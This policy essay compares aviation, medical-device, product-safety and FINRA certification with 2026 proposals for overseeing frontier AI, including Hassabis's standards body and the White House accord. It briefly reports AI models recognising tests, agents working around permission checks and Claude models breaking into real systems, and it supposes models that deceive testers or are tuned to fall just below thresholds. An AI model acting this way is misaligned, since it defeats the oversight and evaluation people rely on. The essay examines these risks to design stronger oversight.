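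In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the change. That November, Boeing surveyed its employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

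Some of the checkers noticed the danger but told Boeing instead of the FAA, and not all of them broke a rule by doing so. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The House committee's staff blamed regulatory capture and cited cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. Defenders of delegation can point out that US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers' staff were already doing much of the certification work. That record is a good argument for delegating checks on familiar parts, but less so for delegating checks on MCAS, which was new to the 737.

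The FAA was also slow to react to the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded them only once China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### The 2020 reform and its results

In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each of a manufacturer's representatives itself and appoint safety advisers to keep in contact with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the law bans undue pressure on representatives. Congress also removed the FAA's duty to "delegate fully" certain functions to authorised companies, as the notes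 to the U.S. Code's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447* show. A later policy in the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* classes a design change to a large aircraft as "major" if it would appreciably affect the aircraft's airworthiness.

Reviews of new designs have become much more demanding. The FAA approved the 737-7 in August 2026 after almost a decade (FAA, 2026). It did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and human factors, and made Boeing redesign the engine's anti-ice system, which could have overheated and weakened the structure around it. The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October (Ryan, 2026). The anti-ice redesign is better evidence of a demanding review than the time taken, because it is the kind of change that the first 737 MAX needed and didn't get.

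Boeing's factories remained a problem. In January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. Walsh reports in *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* that the FAA then capped production at 38 planes a month. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cites an inspector general's finding that five months before the accident, FAA officials had asked their superiors to let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates.

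The FAA had taken over issuing certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, as a test, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some planes on alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026. This is better evidence than a promise to improve, but Boeing knew it was being tested, and the results can't show what its staff will do when fewer inspectors are watching.

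Two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit are still open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on modified aircraft to address new technology in old designs, such as MCAS on the 737.

### Private certifiers and the PIP breast implants

The maker of a riskier medical device in the EU chooses and pays a notified body, a private certifier that a national authority has approved. The notified body audits the company's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, examines the design. With its certificate, the company can sell the device throughout the EU. (In the United States, a government agency approves the riskiest devices itself.)

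Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had a certificate for its silicone breast implants from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. The approved design used medical-grade gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. Surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010. By then PIP had sold implants for about 300,000 women around the world. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

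TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. During those years it never inspected the implants or PIP's business records. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence from the auditors. The quality system that TÜV Rheinland approved may have looked fine on paper, but PIP didn't follow it.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left their liability to national law, and Schmitt lost in the German courts. French courts disagreed with one another for years, but in 2021 an appeal court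 in Paris held TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The EU also adopted a new regulation on medical devices in 2017. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least every five years. For the riskiest devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a company bought match the number of devices it made. This check could have caught PIP, which wasn't buying enough medical gel to fill its implants.

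AI auditors could use this method by comparing a developer's computing bills with the training runs it has disclosed. A large gap would suggest an undisclosed model.

The reform made certification stricter and slower, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, so the conflict of interest remains. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because it feared hospitals would run short of them.

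### Why insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with insurers. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, and the next year he opened a testing laboratory with their support. The insurers had no reason to want lenient tests, because they would have to pay for the fires that dangerous products would cause.

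Manufacturers later took over the cost by paying testing fees, and they can now switch to competing laboratories. UL therefore has much the same conflict of interest as other certifiers. It also has a reputation to protect, since its mark is worth little if shops and building inspectors stop trusting it. Its inspectors make surprise visits to factories to check that the goods still match the sample that passed.

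No general federal law requires a UL mark on a table lamp, but a manufacturer that skips testing by a recognised laboratory will lose much of its market. Many local governments have adopted the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes, and their inspectors look for such a laboratory's approval. Federal workplace rules require this approval for most electrical equipment, and large retailers often refuse to stock goods without it.

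This system can move quickly. In the winter of 2015–16, electric scooters known as hoverboards began catching fire, and UL published safety requirements for them within months. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, had received reports of 52 fires in under three months. In February 2016 it warned companies that scooters not meeting the requirements could face seizure or recall. The new private standard became close to compulsory almost immediately, partly because everyone agreed that scooters shouldn't catch fire. The EU's first AI standard, by comparison, took nearly three and a half years.

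Cloud companies and large customers could act like the retailers and refuse AI models without a recognised certificate, provided they decided separately and didn't organise a boycott. Insurers are less likely to do what they did before, because they can't cover the worst losses.

### What crash-test ratings did to cars

American car makers certify their own models as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and tests them, and it can order a recall. In 1979 it began publishing the results of head-on crash tests at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal standard required. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, now publishes its own ratings, and Euro NCAP, a European programme, has done so since 1997.

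Car makers responded to these ratings even though they could legally sell cars that scored badly. When Euro NCAP published its first results, car makers complained that no car could earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so about five months later.

Better ratings also seem to mean fewer deaths. In 1994 the NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane studied real head-on collisions between a car that had done well in the agency's test and one that had done badly. After allowing for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, the driver of the better car was 20–25% less likely to die. Comparing drivers in the same collision largely removes the worry that better-rated cars only look safer because careful people buy them.

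Manufacturers also design for the particular test. In 2012 the insurers' institute began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did equally well, so the institute started rating the passenger's side too. AI developers could similarly design their systems for a published benchmark.

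American star ratings have mainly measured how well a car protects the people inside it, so buyers who looked only at the stars had no reason to choose a car that was safer for pedestrians. The number of pedestrians killed on American roads rose by about 80% between 2009 and 2022, though the ratings didn't necessarily cause this.

### How AI differs from these products

A certifier can specify what a plane is for, and the FAA checks whether its systems work across the speeds, altitudes and weather in the flight manual. Nobody can write such a manual for a model that both drafts speeches and finds security vulnerabilities. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023) describes how the risk of an AI system varies with its use, from online shopping to weapons. Certifying particular uses would work for a medical tool, but it would do little about a general-purpose model's ability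 to help make a pathogen, because someone misusing the model wouldn't keep to its certified uses.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. The FAA sorts changes to aircraft by their likely effect, but it is hard to know in advance which changes to an AI model matter, since a little extra training can affect behaviour that nobody meant to alter. Narayanan and colleagues recommend re-testing systems as they change, with more rigour where the risk is higher. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI-based medical devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance, including the tests that each change must pass. This approach should suit small updates better than a new model with unfamiliar abilities.

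Aviation's calculations also rely on measured failure rates and on failures being independent. Two AI monitors that are copies of the same model may miss the same dangerous actions, and developers don't have decades of service records from which to estimate how often that happens.

The FAA has also set a guideline for how often a catastrophic failure may happen, but governments have set no such figure for frontier AI.

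Car regulators have already dealt with products that recognise tests, as some AI models do. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had spotted the difference by measuring cars on ordinary roads, and AI testers can likewise compare test results with records of real use. But a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Investigators could look in the code for the software Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written, whereas nobody can reliably find such behaviour by inspecting a model's weights.

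People can also be coached for a test. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again.

Airlines and passengers demand safe planes because their own money and lives are at stake. Companies that buy AI models have much less reason to demand protection against an epidemic, so governments would have to require certification against that danger.

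### Did early aviation have better measurements?

People who want to certify AI now can reply that early aviation lacked good measurements too. They are right. The United States began certifying aircraft designs in 1927, but the one-in-a-billion target comes from work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's history of the target shows how rough it was. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They then assumed that there were at most 100 ways for those systems to cause a catastrophe, and divided the risk equally:

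(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000.

The FAA still uses the figure because the systems that manufacturers have designed using it and the other rules have proved acceptably safe in service. So regulators don't need precise measurements to set a first limit for AI.

Aircraft regulators in the 1960s had decades of crashes to learn from. Plane crashes are hard to hide, and each was small enough for the industry to study it and carry on. A similar record is starting to form for lesser AI failures, such as agents that work around permission checks. If all developers counted these failures the same way, regulators could set a rough limit and adjust it as the figures came in. They can't do this for engineered epidemics, because the first one might kill millions of people.

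For dangers like that, the FAA's rule against single failures is more useful than its billion-hour target. A regulator could require that no single jailbreak, stolen password or faulty filter be enough to give somebody usable instructions for a biological weapon. Testers could check this by switching off one safeguard at a time and trying to get past the rest. A developer whose model failed would know what to fix, though passing wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

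### What AI can copy anyway

Some proposals would regulate frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Separate accident investigation would be among the easiest parts to copy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes but can't write or enforce aviation rules, so it can criticise the FAA without judging its own work. Parties to lawsuits for damages can't use its reports as evidence, which partly separates its findings from disputes over compensation. When Claude models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic did much of the investigation itself, and it found the fourth incident only while preparing files for METR. An outside investigator with a legal right to the logs might have found it sooner.

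Surveillance after release is as necessary for AI, and probably more so, because models change so often. NHTSA buys cars from dealers so that manufacturers can't send it a specially prepared one. AI inspectors could similarly test models through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer which accounts were theirs. They would also need internal records, because no customer account could have revealed that Anthropic's biology filters weren't running on its contractors' chats, just as a tour of PIP's factory didn't reveal what was in the implants.

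The people who check a product should also be different from those who build it, and should not share their loyalties. Boeing's representatives were formally separate from the builders, but they worked for Boeing and had no general duty to tell the FAA their concerns. Frontier AI will have the same problem as long as developers' own staff run most of the tests. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks but doesn't require them to do so. A stronger law would require a developer's safety testers to report any result that crossed a danger threshold directly to a regulator, even if their managers disagreed.

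## Plans for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

The United States has no federal regulator of frontier AI that could receive such reports. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for one, or for a private body that would do much of a regulator's work. The plan that has gone furthest is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers.

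### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

A 1938 law let brokers form associations to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law now requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to such an association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and has about 3,200 member firms, with more than 600,000 registered staff.

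Members fund FINRA through fees based partly on their revenue and number of brokers. Its budget is well over $1 billion a year. An auditor in Gujarat could lose a client by being strict, but a brokerage that resents a FINRA inspection can stop paying FINRA only by leaving it, and then it could no longer deal with the public.

FINRA, a private body, writes most of its own rules, but the SEC, a public agency, has final authority over them. When FINRA wants a new rule, its board approves a draft and sends it to the SEC. The SEC publishes the draft for comment and normally has 45 days to approve or reject it, though it can take up to 240. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules itself.

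FINRA examines every member at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. If an examiner finds that a firm has been charging its customers hidden fees, FINRA's enforcement staff can settle with the firm or bring a case before a panel, usually made up of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a committee inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

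In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine ever, for failures that included giving customers misleading information. The fine was about 3% of Robinhood's revenue for the year. Expulsion is a much bigger threat, because an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public.

### FINRA's record

In most years FINRA bars more than 100 people from the industry and expels a few firms, usually small ones. Critics say it is much gentler with large firms. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports whistleblowers' complaints that FINRA did little about problem brokers at companies such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules.

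FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, according to Kahn. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but it based its list on public records of complaints and violations.

FINRA's worst failures involved frauds at the limits of its authority. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources that certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's firm might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that they had authority over the certificates, and the fraud continued until 2009, reaching about $7 billion. FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that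 they had no power to inspect.

A body for frontier AI could easily have a similar gap. If it examined only models that developers intend to release, it would miss models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release.

### Demis Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American standards body on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, "much like" FINRA. Industry would probably provide most of the money, since the body would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should have a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global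 AI watchdog*).

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". It would test these models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis wants the body to update the tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

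At first, developers would voluntarily share each model "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being released in the United States, wherever the developer was based and whether or not the model was open. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording, "up to", makes 30 days the maximum. A developer could therefore comply by handing over a model three days before release. A serious biology study can take longer than 30 days, and Anthropic has already found that more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

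Even short reviews would need a large staff. If six developers each released six frontier models a year and every review took the full 30 days, the body would have to do 36 reviews a year, about three at a time. It would also have to help developers deal with critical vulnerabilities found after release, which Hassabis includes among its tasks.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. This is the part of his plan most likely to raise antitrust objections, and federal oversight would help to answer them.

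The government's behaviour had made the idea more attractive to developers. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Later that month, the government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's strongest models overnight. Axios reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Developers that fear such intervention may well prefer a predictable regulator to none.

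Many of the people the body would regulate welcomed the plan. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Their support makes the plan more likely to happen, but it isn't much evidence that the plan would be strict.

### Dario Amodei's aviation model

A month earlier, Anthropic had proposed a system closer to the FAA's. Amodei argued that AI models should pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do. The Decoder reports that qualified third parties would test the models, and a government agency could block or withdraw them.

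According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer would also need either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI development.

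The thresholds would exempt start-ups, but they could also miss a small company with a dangerous model. A developer that found a way to train with much less computation could stay below 10^25 operations. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover that model because they measure what it can do, but a developer might train a model to score just below the benchmark threshold. A law could use both tests and cover any model that met either.

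Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it is more confident about some parts of its framework than others and that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* identifies the main disagreement as whether the government alone should have the final say. Amodei wants a federal agency to have the power, from the start, to block a release. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews and let the standards body's tests become compulsory later. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

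OpenAI had also published a domestic plan, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block a deployment. It also warns that most of what the plan needs to work, including the thresholds and the institutions that would assess models, doesn't exist yet.

Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes Amodei's approach. He called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports his view that models would queue for approval while Chinese developers carried on. His worry about delays is reasonable, because the FAA took almost ten years to approve the 737-7. A law could reduce delays by setting a deadline for each review, but lawmakers would then have to decide whether a model could go on sale if the agency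 hadn't finished testing it in time.

### Private checkers with a government licence

A third approach would leave much of the checking to competing private companies, which supporters call independent verification organisations. The government would set the required results, such as a low chance that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and license organisations that could check for them. Each organisation would develop its own methods. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this.

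Competition among verifiers might produce better tests than a single official body would. But developers who choose their own verifier have a reason to pick a lenient one, as securities issuers had with credit rating agencies.

ARI (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, tries to avoid this by making the government the main examiner. Federal staff would test models from the outset and inspect each covered developer's safety practices, checking whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The government could later accredit private verifiers to help, but it alone would impose binding consequences.

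California's SB 53 mainly holds a developer to its own framework and does not address whether that framework is good enough. Judging that would take more expert staff than the federal government has now. The director of CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports a belief that the centre had lost influence in struggles within the administration.

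Any of these plans that makes testing compulsory nationwide would need an act of Congress. OpenAI is backing a bill called FRONTIER, according to Rubio-Licht. The most useful things to check in such a bill are who tests the models and who can stop a release. A bill that required excellent testing of every model but let developers ignore the results would achieve little beyond producing good information.

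### How the federal plan stalled

Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Under the plan, the SEC would supervise the new body, as it supervises FINRA. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had earlier described reports of three factions in the administration. Sacks led one that favoured innovation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions, and Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, preferred voluntary early access to models.

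The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

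The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By late September the three companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would have no government oversight, so it would lack the SEC's part of the FINRA model, including a public agency that approves rules and hears appeals, and the law that requires brokers to join.

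According to 李, the authority would support third-party testing before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also accredit auditors and work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. These are sensible tasks. An agreed rule for reporting incidents would begin to provide the comparable figures that frontier AI lacks.

The working group hasn't decided whether the authority will test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complicated tests. They want to add to CAISI's work but haven't settled how to divide the testing.

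The group hasn't settled who can join either. It doesn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models reached thresholds that the authority would set. A developer outside the authority might then have to accept limits written by three of its competitors.

The people under discussion for chief executive or chair come from both political parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. 李 reports that the working group hadn't yet approached some of the people on its list.

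Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is a possible scientific adviser. She has a lot of experience testing frontier models and has helped write critical reviews of Anthropic's claims. But METR would be an obvious candidate for accreditation as an auditor, so she would need to stay out of that decision or leave METR. The field is small enough that most qualified people have a conflict like this.

The companies haven't said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. It could presumably expel the member or publish its findings. Neither would stop a release, and a member that expected a bad result could leave first.

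### The White House accord

On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

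Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their chief executives had reportedly helped to stop the draft order. The most likely reason is that the accord requires less than the draft order did. It had four commitments, none of which had a date at first.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the work. It formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the accord is voluntary, so the task force has no obvious way to punish a company that doesn't report an incident.

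The companies and the task force agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor in place, and to announce a plan and timetable for technical controls to stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

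Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording only commits each company to attempt the review by then.

These dates are an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. They are much less useful for judging whether the auditor will be any good. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

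The timing is also awkward, because the companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, while the Standards Authority, which is supposed to accredit auditors, may not exist until 2027. A company could sign a long contract with a weak auditor before anyone has decided what qualifications auditors need, though keeping first contracts short would limit the damage.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Anthropic's framework | Standards Authority | White House accord |
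| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Voluntary, later compulsory for frontier models in the US | Compulsory above size thresholds | Undecided | Six companies, voluntary |
| Access | Models up to 30 days before release | Compulsory testing before release | Supports outside testing, may also test models itself | No common terms announced |
| Independence | Mostly industry money, independent majority on the board | Outside testers, with a government agency above them | Three developers are setting it up, without government oversight | Each company hires its own auditor |
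| Publication | Encourages model cards, no stated duty to publish test results | Disclosure rules for developers | Plans rules for reporting incidents | No announced duty to publish auditors' findings |
| Penalties | Eventually, no release in the US | Government can block, delay or withdraw a model | None announced | None announced |

### The case for starting with a private body

Supporters can argue that a self-regulatory body could act faster than Congress and the formal standards bodies, which have both been slow. Three companies that already agree could publish a common rule for reporting incidents within months. If legislation came later, lawmakers would have a year or two of experience to learn from, including evidence about which tests were useless.

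A private body could also pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations matched industry pay, which helped it attract good inspectors. Government agencies usually can't do this, and frontier developers pay much more than electricity companies.

The plan also has a better chance of happening than a new federal agency. Sacks thought Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves other questions unanswered. If both an AI company and a libertarian think tank can accept the institution, it may survive changes of government.

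The argument that a private body can start quickly is strong for tasks that need only agreement, such as common definitions and incident reports. It is weaker for stopping a dangerous model, because a body that starts without the power to stop anything may still lack that power two years later.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understands the practical reasons for a voluntary start but wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, according to Kahn. Hassabis's version lacks one. He would make the tests compulsory once they were "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that or by when, so developers could always argue that the tests needed another year. A fixed date would work better, with a public explanation if the government missed it.

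### The case against

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the issuers that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry governors on its board. This doesn't fully solve it, because people who represent the public can develop conflicts of interest over time. A former official who joins a similar board for AI might later invest in an AI company or hope to work for one.

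The same article recommends separating the people who define "safe" from those who run the tests, and funding them differently. AI companies would not fund the people who write the safety specifications, but they would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. This is a good idea, and a foundation or a government could probably afford to fund the specifications, since writing a standard costs far less than running large tests on frontier models.

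Secrecy would be a harder problem for an AI body than for FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If it classified most of its findings, the public would have to trust another institution that it couldn't check. Publishing only which models had passed and which tests the body had run would help others while revealing little to spies.

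Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to how the large companies decide "who writes them". Axios adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't.

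Exempting less capable models addresses part of this complaint, but it doesn't help a small company whose first frontier model has to pass tests its rivals helped design. The body could charge fees in proportion to revenue and give outsiders a majority on the committee that sets the thresholds. If it does neither, Gomez's suspicion will look more reasonable.

Critics' strongest objection is about enforcement. FINRA can close a brokerage, yet former insiders accuse it of being too soft on big ones. The Standards Authority would start with far fewer and far richer members, and no known power over them. If the largest of three founders threatened to leave, the other two would find it very hard to enforce the rules.

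Foreign models limit what any American plan can achieve. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models might have dangerous abilities that no government could control. An agency can keep a company from selling a model in the United States, but it can't recall one that people around the world have already downloaded. Kahn adds that a country building a model for its own military wouldn't care about access to the American market. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards.

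### Can Congress give a private body public power?

A voluntary body creates little constitutional difficulty, since companies can agree to let a private organisation inspect them. It would be harder to justify if Congress made the body's rules compulsory, because leaders whom nobody elected and the president didn't appoint would then be using public power over companies that never agreed to join.

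American courts have long considered how much regulatory power a private body may hold. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld another coal law, which let producers propose prices but left the decision to a federal commission. Roughly, the rule is now that a private body may advise and assist an agency as long as the agency makes the real decision. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps run, because the Federal Communications Commission remains in charge.

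Horse racing shows that a self-regulatory body's legality can depend on how much power its supervising agency has over its rules. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the job of writing national safety rules for the sport. A federal appeals court ruled against the arrangement in 2022 because the supervising agency, the Federal Trade Commission, couldn't change the rules. Within weeks Congress gave the commission that power.

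A FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage that had raised a customer account fee to $5,000 a month, and FINRA later tried to expel it through a faster procedure. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion could put the firm out of business first. The court didn't find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional.

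For an AI body, this suggests that a federal agency should approve the compulsory rules and be able to rewrite them. The agency would need to understand the rules well enough to challenge them. The SEC has supervised FINRA for many years, but it has no special knowledge of virology or of how a model might deceive its testers. CAISI knows more about these subjects but has much less experience as a regulator. If the agency approved whatever the private body sent it, the arrangement might satisfy a court but leave the developers in charge.

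The Alpine decision also makes emergencies harder to handle. A model that stays available for another two months during an appeal could help somebody prepare an attack, which is a more serious harm than the further fraud a brokerage may commit in that time. The safest design would let the private body send urgent findings to the agency within hours, and let the agency issue a temporary order under its own name. The developer could then appeal while the model was off the market.
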